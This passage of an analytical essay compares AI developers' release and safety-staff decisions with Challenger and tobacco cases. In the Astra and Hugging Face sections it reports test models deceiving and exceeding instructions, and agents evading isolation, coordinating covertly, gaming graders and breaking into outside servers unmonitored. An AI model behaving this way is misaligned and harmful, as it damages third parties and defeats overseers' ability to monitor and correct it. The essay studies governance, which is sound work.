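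OpenAI went further and cancelled a release. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, would not come out because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Nobody watches those tasks closely enough to catch such behaviour.

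The cancellation is good evidence that alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, can now stop a launch at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had already described "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for that earlier model. The case is weaker evidence about the burden of proof. The tests had found bad behaviour, so even a company that releases any model not shown to be unsafe would have stopped. OpenAI also had less to lose by waiting, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month. Its decision on a model that passed the tests but left a few testers uneasy would show more clearly whether the burden of proof has shifted.

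### Why a reversal is easy to miss

The reversal took place in a single evening at NASA, but at an AI company it could happen gradually over several models while the written rule stays the same.

This is easiest when a threshold depends on staff opinion. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case about misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. That month the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

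Suppose staff are confident that one model cannot do a junior researcher's job, and merely doubt that the next one can. Both times, the company records that the model has not crossed the threshold, but the second time it has given the model the benefit of the doubt. An outsider could notice this only if the company published how sure its staff were and how many disagreed. Anthropic did disclose that it found this judgment difficult, and it did not rely on staff judgments alone. It also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

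A developer can also change the definition of a threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, saying the earlier version had proved difficult to put into practice. The company does not count the threshold as crossed if AI progress is steady or slowing overall, even if it estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic argues that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that steady progress doesn't qualify. But the same threshold determines when its promises to delay apply, so a technical change to the definition also changes what an objector has to show.

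Saturated tests create a similar ambiguity. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate a capable model from a dangerous one. Staff often start with a test that is easier than the real task, because a model that fails the test almost certainly can't do the task. Once models pass, a company following a rule-out rule should add safeguards. Someone who wants to release the model without them can correctly object that passing an easy test doesn't prove the model is dangerous. If the company treats that objection as enough to justify release, it has switched to a threshold rule without changing its written policy.

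Vague wording makes these changes harder to spot. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. An objector who doesn't know how much risk the company accepts can't tell how much evidence would be enough.

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that the burden of proof in AI releases already falls on "those arguing to wait". Its main example is that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing that same model, and described this as a risk it was monitoring. The piece compares this to NASA's acceptance of O-ring damage. It also criticises Anthropic for promising in 2023 to define the next safety level, ASL-4, before training models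 that needed ASL-3, and still not having defined it by April 2026. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic's changelog shows that it dropped the commitment in March 2025, two months before it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4. The change does show, however, that a company can remove a burden by revising its policy. What happened with Opus 4 and GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the piece's claim about who bears the burden is too strong for the industry as a whole.

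### Whether anyone can prove a model safe

Developers reply that no test can prove a general-purpose model safe, because a chatbot, unlike a booster joint with its single function, receives requests that nobody anticipated. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that "our evals won't catch everything" and noted that many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. On this view, a company that had to prove its models safe could never release any, including those that would do a great deal of good.

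The developers are right about proof, but the rule does not require proof from either side. It requires the chance of disaster to be below C/L, the cost of delay divided by the cost of the disaster. If a bad update would do five times as much harm as a delay, releasing it makes sense at any risk below 20%, and good results from a trial with users may be enough. If it would do 100,000 times as much harm, the limit is 0.001%, and tests that found no problem would fall far short of showing that the risk is that low. The reply therefore supports a light burden for harms that are mild and easy to undo, which arguably included most of what GPT-4o did. For weapons or loss of control, it supports stronger safeguards before release.

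When tests miss safety problems, objectors also lack evidence of them. A company that cites the limits of testing to excuse itself from proving a model is safe therefore shouldn't require objectors to prove the model is dangerous.

Most of the harm from a delay falls on the company, which loses sales and risks falling behind competitors, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore accept too much risk, even if its staff estimate the probabilities honestly.

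The developers have a better argument when they ask what a delay would achieve, because waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk. OpenAI, for example, used its two-week training pause in 2026 to strengthen the isolation of its research systems and extend its monitoring. Safety staff who want a delay will usually have a stronger case if they can name the test or repair it would allow.

Suppose four competing developers have models that are equally useful to an attacker. The chance of a disaster is 1% whether one of them releases or all four do, and the disaster would cause a thousand times the loss of one company's delay. A developer that waits alone bears the loss from its delay and prevents nothing. If all four wait until they have safeguards that remove the danger, they bear the loss of four delays and prevent an expected loss equal to ten. Anthropic's reason for making its promises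 conditional is therefore sound in a case like this, but if every developer acts on it, the result is worse than if all had waited.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed common rules that would require every developer to show that adequate safeguards were in place before passing each successive capability threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold should lie or what evidence a developer would need to pass it.

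## Schedule pressure and shortened testing

A company can put the burden of proof in the right place and still give its staff too little time to gather evidence. Schedule pressure comes from a fixed or competitive deadline that shortens testing or makes it harder to object. The Rogers Commission gave it a chapter in its report on Challenger. Forty years later, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had cited a release date when two employees warned them about poorly monitored tests. Months after the warning, models under test attacked another company.

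### What a deadline does to testing

Schedule pressure most obviously leaves less time to test. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that testers would need two months on average to find, with the same chance of finding it on each day they keep looking. They have a 95% chance of finding it in six months and an 11% chance in one week. If they initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had such an ability, finding nothing in six months should lower their estimate to about 0.5%, but finding nothing in a week should lower it only to 9%. Staff could truthfully report after either test that they had found nothing, but they would have learned little from the short one.

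An objection also has worse consequences near a deadline, both for the company and for the person who raises it. A week's delay may do far more harm in May than in January, once customers and other teams have planned around a launch. In the earlier formula, the cost of delay C has risen while the risk has stayed the same, so a company may reasonably tolerate somewhat more risk close to a launch. But the person who objects also annoys colleagues and perhaps damages their own career. That doesn't benefit the company, and it may keep people from raising doubts that managers would have wanted to hear.

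Finally, a manager can give the launch date itself as the reason not to delay. Managers are entitled to decide that the risk doesn't justify a delay, but they need some idea of how large the risk is. One check is whether the manager's answer would change if the danger were ten times as great. A manager who says only that the launch is on the 13th would presumably give the same answer.

Competition between firms often produces these dates, but it is a separate problem. Some OpenAI staff were warning about weak security even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on five people familiar with the matter. They told top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily get sensitive information about the company's technology.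 Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

Security measures slow down much of a company's work, so a company in a race always has a reason to put them off, even when, as in that dispute, no particular release date is the issue. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and one of the sources said that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

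Schedule pressure and competition need different remedies. Delaying a launch by a month relieves schedule pressure, at least for a while, but does little about competition, which requires a rule that binds all the rivals.

### NASA's flight rate

The Rogers Commission traced the schedule pressure on NASA to its commitments to customers and the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main way of reaching space. One early plan was to fly every week. NASA lowered its target several times but in 1985 still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. The commission found that the nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system, and it doubted that NASA could have flown the 14 scheduled for 1986. Spare parts were so scarce that technicians took them from one orbiter to use in another. Staff were also falling behind on crew-training software, so later crews would have had less time to train.

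Flying more often left less time to learn from each flight. The commission found that NASA's rules did not ensure that staff identified and dealt with a critical fault from one flight before the next took off. NASA held the main readiness review for Challenger's last flight on 15 January 1986, while the previous mission was still in orbit.

That previous mission had slipped from December into January, which delayed Challenger. NASA had planned Challenger's flight for July 1985, then for November, then for late January. It moved the launch from 22 January to the 23rd, then the 25th, then the 26th. It called off the launch on the 26th because of the weather forecast, and on the 27th because of a faulty hatch handle and then crosswinds. When the Thiokol engineers objected that evening, they were asking for yet another delay.

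Thiokol had its own reasons to avoid annoying NASA. It was the only supplier of the booster motors, but NASA was looking into a second supplier, and Thiokol was negotiating its next contract. Its existing contract penalised it for a booster failure, so it also had a commercial reason not to launch. But Thiokol's managers thought a failure was unlikely, while a refusal was certain to displease NASA that night.

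Schedule pressure left less time for testing before the Challenger launch. NASA and Thiokol kept flying the shuttle while they were still redesigning the joint, and on the evening before the launch the engineers had under an hour to prepare their charts. Mulloy's remark about waiting until April put more pressure on them not to object.

There is less evidence that anyone used the date itself as a reason. Mulloy and Hardy argued mainly about the data, though they treated gaps in it unfairly. The commission also rejected the suspicion that someone outside NASA had pressed for a launch that day. It concluded instead that the need to fly a certain number of missions on time may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns.

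### Testing time at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and the company invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. The previous summer, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously, and it had a new procedure for checking whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. Three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, told The Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through this procedure to meet the launch date.

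*OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, an article in The Decoder, quotes one of the sources as saying "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners. But The Verge reported that another representative, whom the Post did not name, acknowledged that OpenAI had compressed the safety review into one week. The representative called this "not the best way to do it" and said the company was rethinking its approach.

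The shortened test is the best-supported part of the story because a representative of OpenAI confirmed what the staff had said. The party invitations are weaker evidence, but they suggest that the company expected the tests to end in approval. A tester who found a serious problem would have disrupted plans that colleagues had already made. None of these accounts describes a manager responding to a specific concern by citing the date.

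The following April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days for evaluations that had previously taken months. It cited eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some o3 testers had less than a week with the model, which was trained to reason at length before answering.

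OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. This answer is partly reasonable, because the amount of searching matters more than the number of days. In the example above, staff who searched ten times as fast would have a 69% chance of finding the dangerous ability in a week, instead of 11%. But automation does not speed up every test. A study of whether novices can follow a model's laboratory instructions takes as long as the novices need. Automated tests also tend to miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, and people may need weeks with a new model to notice those. The 2025 reports are good evidence that testers had less time, but weaker evidence that the testing got worse.

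### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could find and exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, with each copy using software tools to carry out a long task by itself. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on keeping the agents away from the internet and from one another.

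The agents got round both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to an OpenAI technical report from that August. On 20 July OpenAI connected the break-in with its tests, and it disclosed this the next day.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the software that scored them. According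 to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene earlier. The table follows the company's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
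| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal system | They took the system offline and closed the routes they knew of, and tests resumed on 7 July |
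| 19 July | Another alert pointed to unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". The second wording is a stronger admission because it implies that staff already knew enough to act.

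OpenAI also did not run its automated monitors on these tests. The monitors read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, and they already covered many of OpenAI's largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since used the incident to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour.

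### The two employees' warning

Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, either to gauge their abilities or to keep them secure. The executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. This account comes from Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times story.

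The reporters saw messages in which the employees described their worries, so there is little doubt that the employees gave the warning. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes only from the workers, who spoke anonymously. The reporters do not say explicitly how they know what the executives replied.

OpenAI responded to the story in general terms. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a longer Chinese version, quoted the spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the company takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its safety practices faster. In the quoted remarks, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with the two employees. The employees also said that colleagues had been raising concerns about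 testing for months, and that the company either ignored the concerns or acted too slowly.

The Times reported that executives heard the two employees' warning and gave a reason for going ahead, so "overruled" is more accurate than the paper's word, "ignored." The case is also the clearest example so far of executives using a date as a reason in itself. As reported, they did not claim that the monitoring was adequate or the risk was small.

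They may have had better arguments that the story leaves out, such as that isolating the agents made monitoring unnecessary. But the employees were probably asking for little. They wanted better monitoring, and OpenAI was at some point running suitable monitors on other work, so extending them might have taken some computing power and engineers' time. If that would have removed even a small chance of an attack on another company, it was very likely worth a short delay.

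### Whether the deadline caused the attack

The employees turned out to be right about the monitoring, but that does not show that the release date caused the attack. Their emails concerned models that OpenAI wanted to release on time, whereas OpenAI says the research model that did most of the damage was never intended for release. It is plausible that the company got used to running unmonitored tests when it was in a hurry and then ran others the same way, but nothing published so far establishes this.

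OpenAI blames training that rewarded cheating, impossible tasks, safeguards that did not extend to internal tests, and weak procedures for passing warnings on, but it does not list deadlines as a cause. These causes do not explain why the monitors were not running. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. That gap matters most for 27 June. The on-call staff may have let the test continue because stopping it would have caused a delay, or because the activity looked harmless to them.

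The outside investigators could not settle this either, because their findings are good evidence about the agents but almost none about the managers. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their remit did not include the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

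Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, offered another explanation. He wrote that the incident showed the company had underestimated what its models could do in the real world, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. On this view, OpenAI left the tests unmonitored because it saw little danger in them. This explanation fits the decision of 27 June quite well. It also fits later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, which had different release schedules. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that both companies said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

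Brockman's explanation and the employees' are compatible. Executives who think a test is harmless will see no reason to let it delay a release, and if they are in a hurry, they have less time to find out that they are wrong. But at least two people at OpenAI had not underestimated the problem and had told the executives. Even if the company misjudged the danger in good faith, it could have corrected its mistake by taking them seriously.

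A short pause in testing may have contributed to the problems in early July. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that someone had taken over an internal system, and it restarted the tests two days later. By then its staff had removed the access they knew about, but those in charge had not realized that agents were cooperating. On 8 July the agents found a new way to cooperate. A longer pause would have given the team that had seen the message board in May more time to pass on what it knew. OpenAI has not explained why it restarted so soon, so the reason could have been schedule pressure or confidence in the repairs.

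OpenAI delayed Astra and then, in September, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. An executive there can evidently put a safety objection ahead of the schedule, but both decisions came after a public accident had made the danger much harder to dismiss.

### When the test itself is dangerous

Testing a booster joint for longer might have delayed the shuttle, but it would not have endangered the crew. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, happened during a test. If a model can break into computer systems, a longer test without proper monitoring may be more dangerous than a short one, so safety staff need time to prepare a test as well as to run it.

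This also changes when an objection is useful. Developers tend to do their main checks before a release, when any dangerous test has already taken place, and a model that the company never plans to release may not reach those checks at all. Since the attack, OpenAI has required monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. If the company follows these rules, an employee with the same worry as the two who wrote the emails can point to a requirement, and an executive who wants to go ahead without monitoring will have to justify an exception.

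## Reassignment, dismissal and closed teams

A monitoring requirement helps an employee only while they have the job and the access needed to notice a breach. Companies have sometimes responded to an unwelcome warning by removing the person who gave it or closing the group that produced the evidence. They also reassign and dismiss people for ordinary reasons, and outsiders often can't tell which has happened.

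### Four ways to remove an objector

A reassigned objector keeps a salary but gets new duties, and the company can describe the change as routine. Existing evidence survives, but whoever inherits the work may not follow it up, and the objector may no longer be allowed to. 3M, for instance, restricted Kris Hansen, a chemist who had found PFOS in blood samples, to analyses that others assigned. Colleagues may suspect that a reassignment is a punishment without being sure. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over OpenAI's preparedness team in July 2024, and by the following April he was an intern on a healthcare team there. He presented this as his own choice to return to technical work, but the same change of title could have followed a quarrel.

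A company can also leave someone's title alone but take away their access to data, meetings or outside contacts, and colleagues outside the immediate team may never notice. Losing access probably matters more at an AI developer than it did at Thiokol. A rocket engineer could go on arguing from old photographs and memos, whereas a researcher can't repeat an experiment without the model, its logs and the computing power to run it.

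Dismissed employees leave the company's documents behind, so they often have to argue their case from memory. They are also freer to speak in public, subject to any secrecy agreement. Colleagues notice a dismissal, but few learn the reason for it.

A company can close a team without punishing anyone. Its members can keep their salaries and even their research topics in other groups. But there may then be no one with the budget or the duty to answer the team's original question. A manager who wants fewer awkward findings can therefore close the team without confronting an objector.

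### McDonald and Boisjoly after they testified

Thiokol's engineers had trouble with their employer even before they gave evidence on Challenger. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly recalled that company lawyers advised witnesses to answer the presidential commission's questions only with yes or no and to volunteer nothing. He had about two hours to prepare notes for the hearing of 14 February 1986, while management had its publications department produce formal charts of its version. Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald ignored the lawyers, and Boisjoly noticed obvious tension with management afterwards. Thiokol later told Congress that it had advised its employees to speak the truth. Both accounts could be accurate, since a witness can answer truthfully and still omit whatever nobody asks about.

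That spring Thiokol took McDonald off the booster project and gave his staff to others. Boisjoly kept working on the redesign of the joint, but the company cut him off from NASA. In May a Thiokol executive named Garrison met Senators Slade Gorton and Donald Riegle to answer the charge that these changes were punishments. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*, he strongly denied that NASA had anything to do with them. This left open whether Thiokol had punished the men on its own initiative. Gorton said after the meeting that he still had "real reservations" about how management had acted.

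Thiokol gained a good deal from keeping McDonald, whom it had tried to sideline. After members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts, the company put him in charge of redesigning the joint. He stayed until he retired in 2001, and the redesigned boosters flew on 110 more missions without a repeat of the accident.

Boisjoly fared much worse. He went on sick leave that summer and never returned to his job. In *Challenger's Whistle-Blower*, Pennisi described him as ostracised while he tried to start several new careers. He sued Thiokol for a billion dollars and NASA for ten million, and wrote in *Accountability* that he wanted compensation for lost salary and a "ruined career". A federal court dismissed his claims in 1988.

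Congress could threaten something that Thiokol badly needed, and the company could easily give McDonald a senior post. Congress had no comparable way to restore Boisjoly's health or make his colleagues speak to him. The pressure also came after seven deaths, a televised explosion and a public inquiry. Senators would probably not have asked about an engineer who had lost his post for objecting to an earlier launch that went well.

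### The nicotine laboratory at Philip Morris

DeNoble and Mele did not start out as objectors. Philip Morris hired DeNoble in 1980 to help find a substitute for nicotine that would have the same effect on the brain but do less harm to the heart. To compare substances, the laboratory first had to measure how rewarding nicotine itself was. In the lever-pressing experiments, rats received each dose through a tube into a vein and pressed much more for nicotine than for salt water.

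In 1983 the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted a paper on these results, and Philip Morris had the researchers withdraw it. Smokers and their families were suing cigarette makers at the time, and the industry denied that nicotine was addictive. DeNoble testified to Congress in 1994 that a manager had told him the laboratory was generating information the company did not want, because it could hurt the company in court. In April 1984 Philip Morris told the two men to stop their experiments and kill the animals, and it soon cleared out the laboratory.

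The basic finding was already public before the closure. Steven Goldberg and colleagues had reported in *Science* in 1981 that monkeys would work for nicotine. But the public did not learn until ten years after the closure that a cigarette maker had found the same thing in its own laboratory. The closure also ended the search for a less harmful substitute. DeNoble and Mele finally published some of their data in *Psychopharmacology* in 2006.

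Thiokol reassigned McDonald after the commission had already heard the damaging evidence, so the move could not suppress it. Philip Morris closed its laboratory before most of the public knew the laboratory existed, which also prevented further findings. An AI company that wanted to avoid bad news could gain more by closing a research team than by demoting a critic, if few outsiders knew what the team was working on.

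### How often whistleblowers say they suffered for it

Individual stories can't show how common such treatment is. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They took most of the cases from shareholder lawsuits, left out firms with less than $750 million in assets, and traced who first brought each fraud to light. Employees accounted for about 17%, more than either auditors or the stock-market regulator. Of the employees whose names were known, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

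That 82% covers only employees whose cases became public, so it can't be read as the chance that anyone who raises a concern will suffer for it. Suppose 100 employees report a problem to their managers, who fix it in 80 cases without punishing anyone. The other 20 go public, and 16 of them lose their jobs. A study of only the public cases would find a punishment rate of 80%, although the rate among all 100 was 16%. The 82% could also be too low, because it would leave out employees whom a company punished into silence before the fraud came out. It also rests on the accounts of a few dozen employees at most, and their employers might have given different ones.

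The study also concerned fraud, which is illegal and can usually be proved in the end. Safety staff at AI companies mostly warn about things that are legal and may never happen. They probably have even less protection once they go outside the company, but the study has no data on that. It does support the narrower conclusion that employees who expose large firms under their own names very often report suffering for it.

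### OpenAI's closed safety teams

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it, over four years, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Silicon UK described the team's job as ensuring that OpenAI's research did not inadvertently create a rogue superintelligence. That December, the team published its first results, on a method that might let people supervise models more capable than themselves.

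The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, whose head, Miles Brundage, was leaving. That team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most valuable work.

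OpenAI presented the end of Superalignment as a way to integrate safety more deeply into its research. This can be a good reason to close a team, because researchers who sit with the people training a model may learn of a problem sooner than a separate team would. OpenAI's work on alignment did continue, and two years later alignment tests stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Philip Morris, by contrast, didn't move its nicotine research anywhere.

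But a separate team has its own budget and leader, and can choose questions that no product group wants. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI kept those advantages. In August 2024, Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. He could not speak for everyone who had left, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. If he was right, the closure mattered partly because nobody with Leike's or Sutskever's standing was left to argue for publication.

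In 2026, the company and the press disagreed about whether the preparedness team had closed. The team's name on an organisation chart is a poor guide to that. More useful evidence would be how much computing power the group received before and after the change, whether its head could still take a finding to the chief executive, and which projects stopped.

### Dismissals in 2024 and January 2026

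OpenAI dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking a month before its Superalignment team closed. Leopold Aschenbrenner was a member of that team, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what information the two had allegedly leaked (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*).

Aschenbrenner later said that he had given the board a memo about weak security against foreign spies, and that HR had formally warned him for it. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI denied that his internal concerns had led to his dismissal. Even if the official reason was false, the security memo may not have been the real one. Another possible reason is that he was, according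 to Woo and Palazzolo, an ally of Sutskever, who had joined the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, a few months earlier.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of stronger legislation, this happened within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

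The timing is suspicious, but a company has to investigate a complaint of discrimination whoever is accused, and an executive can be right about child safety and still have treated a colleague badly. It would help to know when the male employee complained, and whether the people who judged the complaint had also opposed the executive over the launch. Sayidali and colleagues don't claim to have proved retaliation. They argue that almost nobody could, and that this in itself discourages those who remain.

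### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI dismissed three more safety employees in the week of 28 September 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had both worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was its technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI told reporters on 1 October that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they published a letter on 8 October, the company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported the company's further claims that each of the three had violated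 policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies for safety. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied being the source of a press report about a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor. They said the report had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. They also answered for each person separately:

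- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing the rules for an investigation without precedent. He added on social media that OpenAI told him orally that his way of communicating with METR was the reason, without saying what he had said or when.
- Balesni had dealt with outsiders as part of an effort to get several companies to keep their models monitorable. He had checked with his managers, understood that senior people supported the work, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
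- Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to end this access when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

The two sides may disagree less about what happened than about whether OpenAI had permitted it. Korbak and Balesni accept that they talked a great deal to outsiders, and say this was their job. OpenAI could agree and still object to something specific they shared. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property. An outsider can't tell which account is right without knowing what the documents contained.

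Wang's account should be the easiest to check. An IT request dated before the incident would confirm that she had tried to give up the access, and the email system should have recorded which messages she opened.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specifics. The company may have good reasons for saying little in public. Details could expose the information it wants to protect, invite a lawsuit or harm the reputations of the people it dismissed. Those reasons don't explain why it told the researchers so little, if the researchers' account is correct. Balesni invited the company to send them its specific concerns directly and predicted that it would not, because he considered the stated reason a pretext. The researchers also complained of a rumour about a shared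 board-level memo, which they said nobody had raised with them.

Later events have not settled the matter. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI brought METR and other evaluators onto its premises in November. This is some evidence against the idea that it wanted to shut outsiders out, though it had promised such access in September, and backing out after the letter would have done it serious harm. At the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). This was a request, whereas the members of Congress who helped McDonald had threatened his employer's main source of business. No independent body had published findings on the dismissals by early December.

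### What would distinguish retaliation from misconduct

Proving retaliation means showing that the company would not have dismissed the person for the same conduct if he or she had never raised a concern. A dismissal can be retaliatory even if the misconduct was real, for instance when managers overlook careless handling of documents by most people but punish a critic for it.

A single dismissal is weak evidence of retaliation. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff, 40 of whom have raised serious concerns, and each employee has a 2% chance of being dismissed in a given year, regardless of what they have said. The company will dismiss at least one of the 40 in more than half of all years. A series of dismissals would be stronger evidence. If eight of the next ten people dismissed had raised concerns, the probability of that happening by chance would be about one in 13,000. Even that would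 not prove retaliation, because staff who raise concerns may also talk more to outside experts and so have more chances to break confidentiality rules.

The details of a case therefore matter more than its timing. The table shows how five kinds of evidence apply to the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

| Evidence | Suggests retaliation | Suggests real misconduct | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
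| The rule | Vague, or written afterwards | Clear and in force at the time | OpenAI calls its policies clear; the researchers say some were still being written |
| Treatment of others | Colleagues did the same and kept their jobs | The company dismissed others for it, critics or not | Not public |
| Start of the investigation | Soon after a concern | Before any concern, or after an unrelated security alert | Not public |
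| The stated reason | Changes, or stays too vague to answer | Specific, written down and consistent | Consistent in public, but unspecific |
| What the person shared | Harmless or approved material | Secrets, without permission | Disputed |

Korbak and colleagues noted that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in favour of slowing AI development, so the company evidently did not dismiss everyone who spoke out. It could still have singled out people who were unusually influential or had unusually close ties to outside groups. The public evidence does not establish either retaliation or serious misconduct.

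### Why colleagues may fall silent either way

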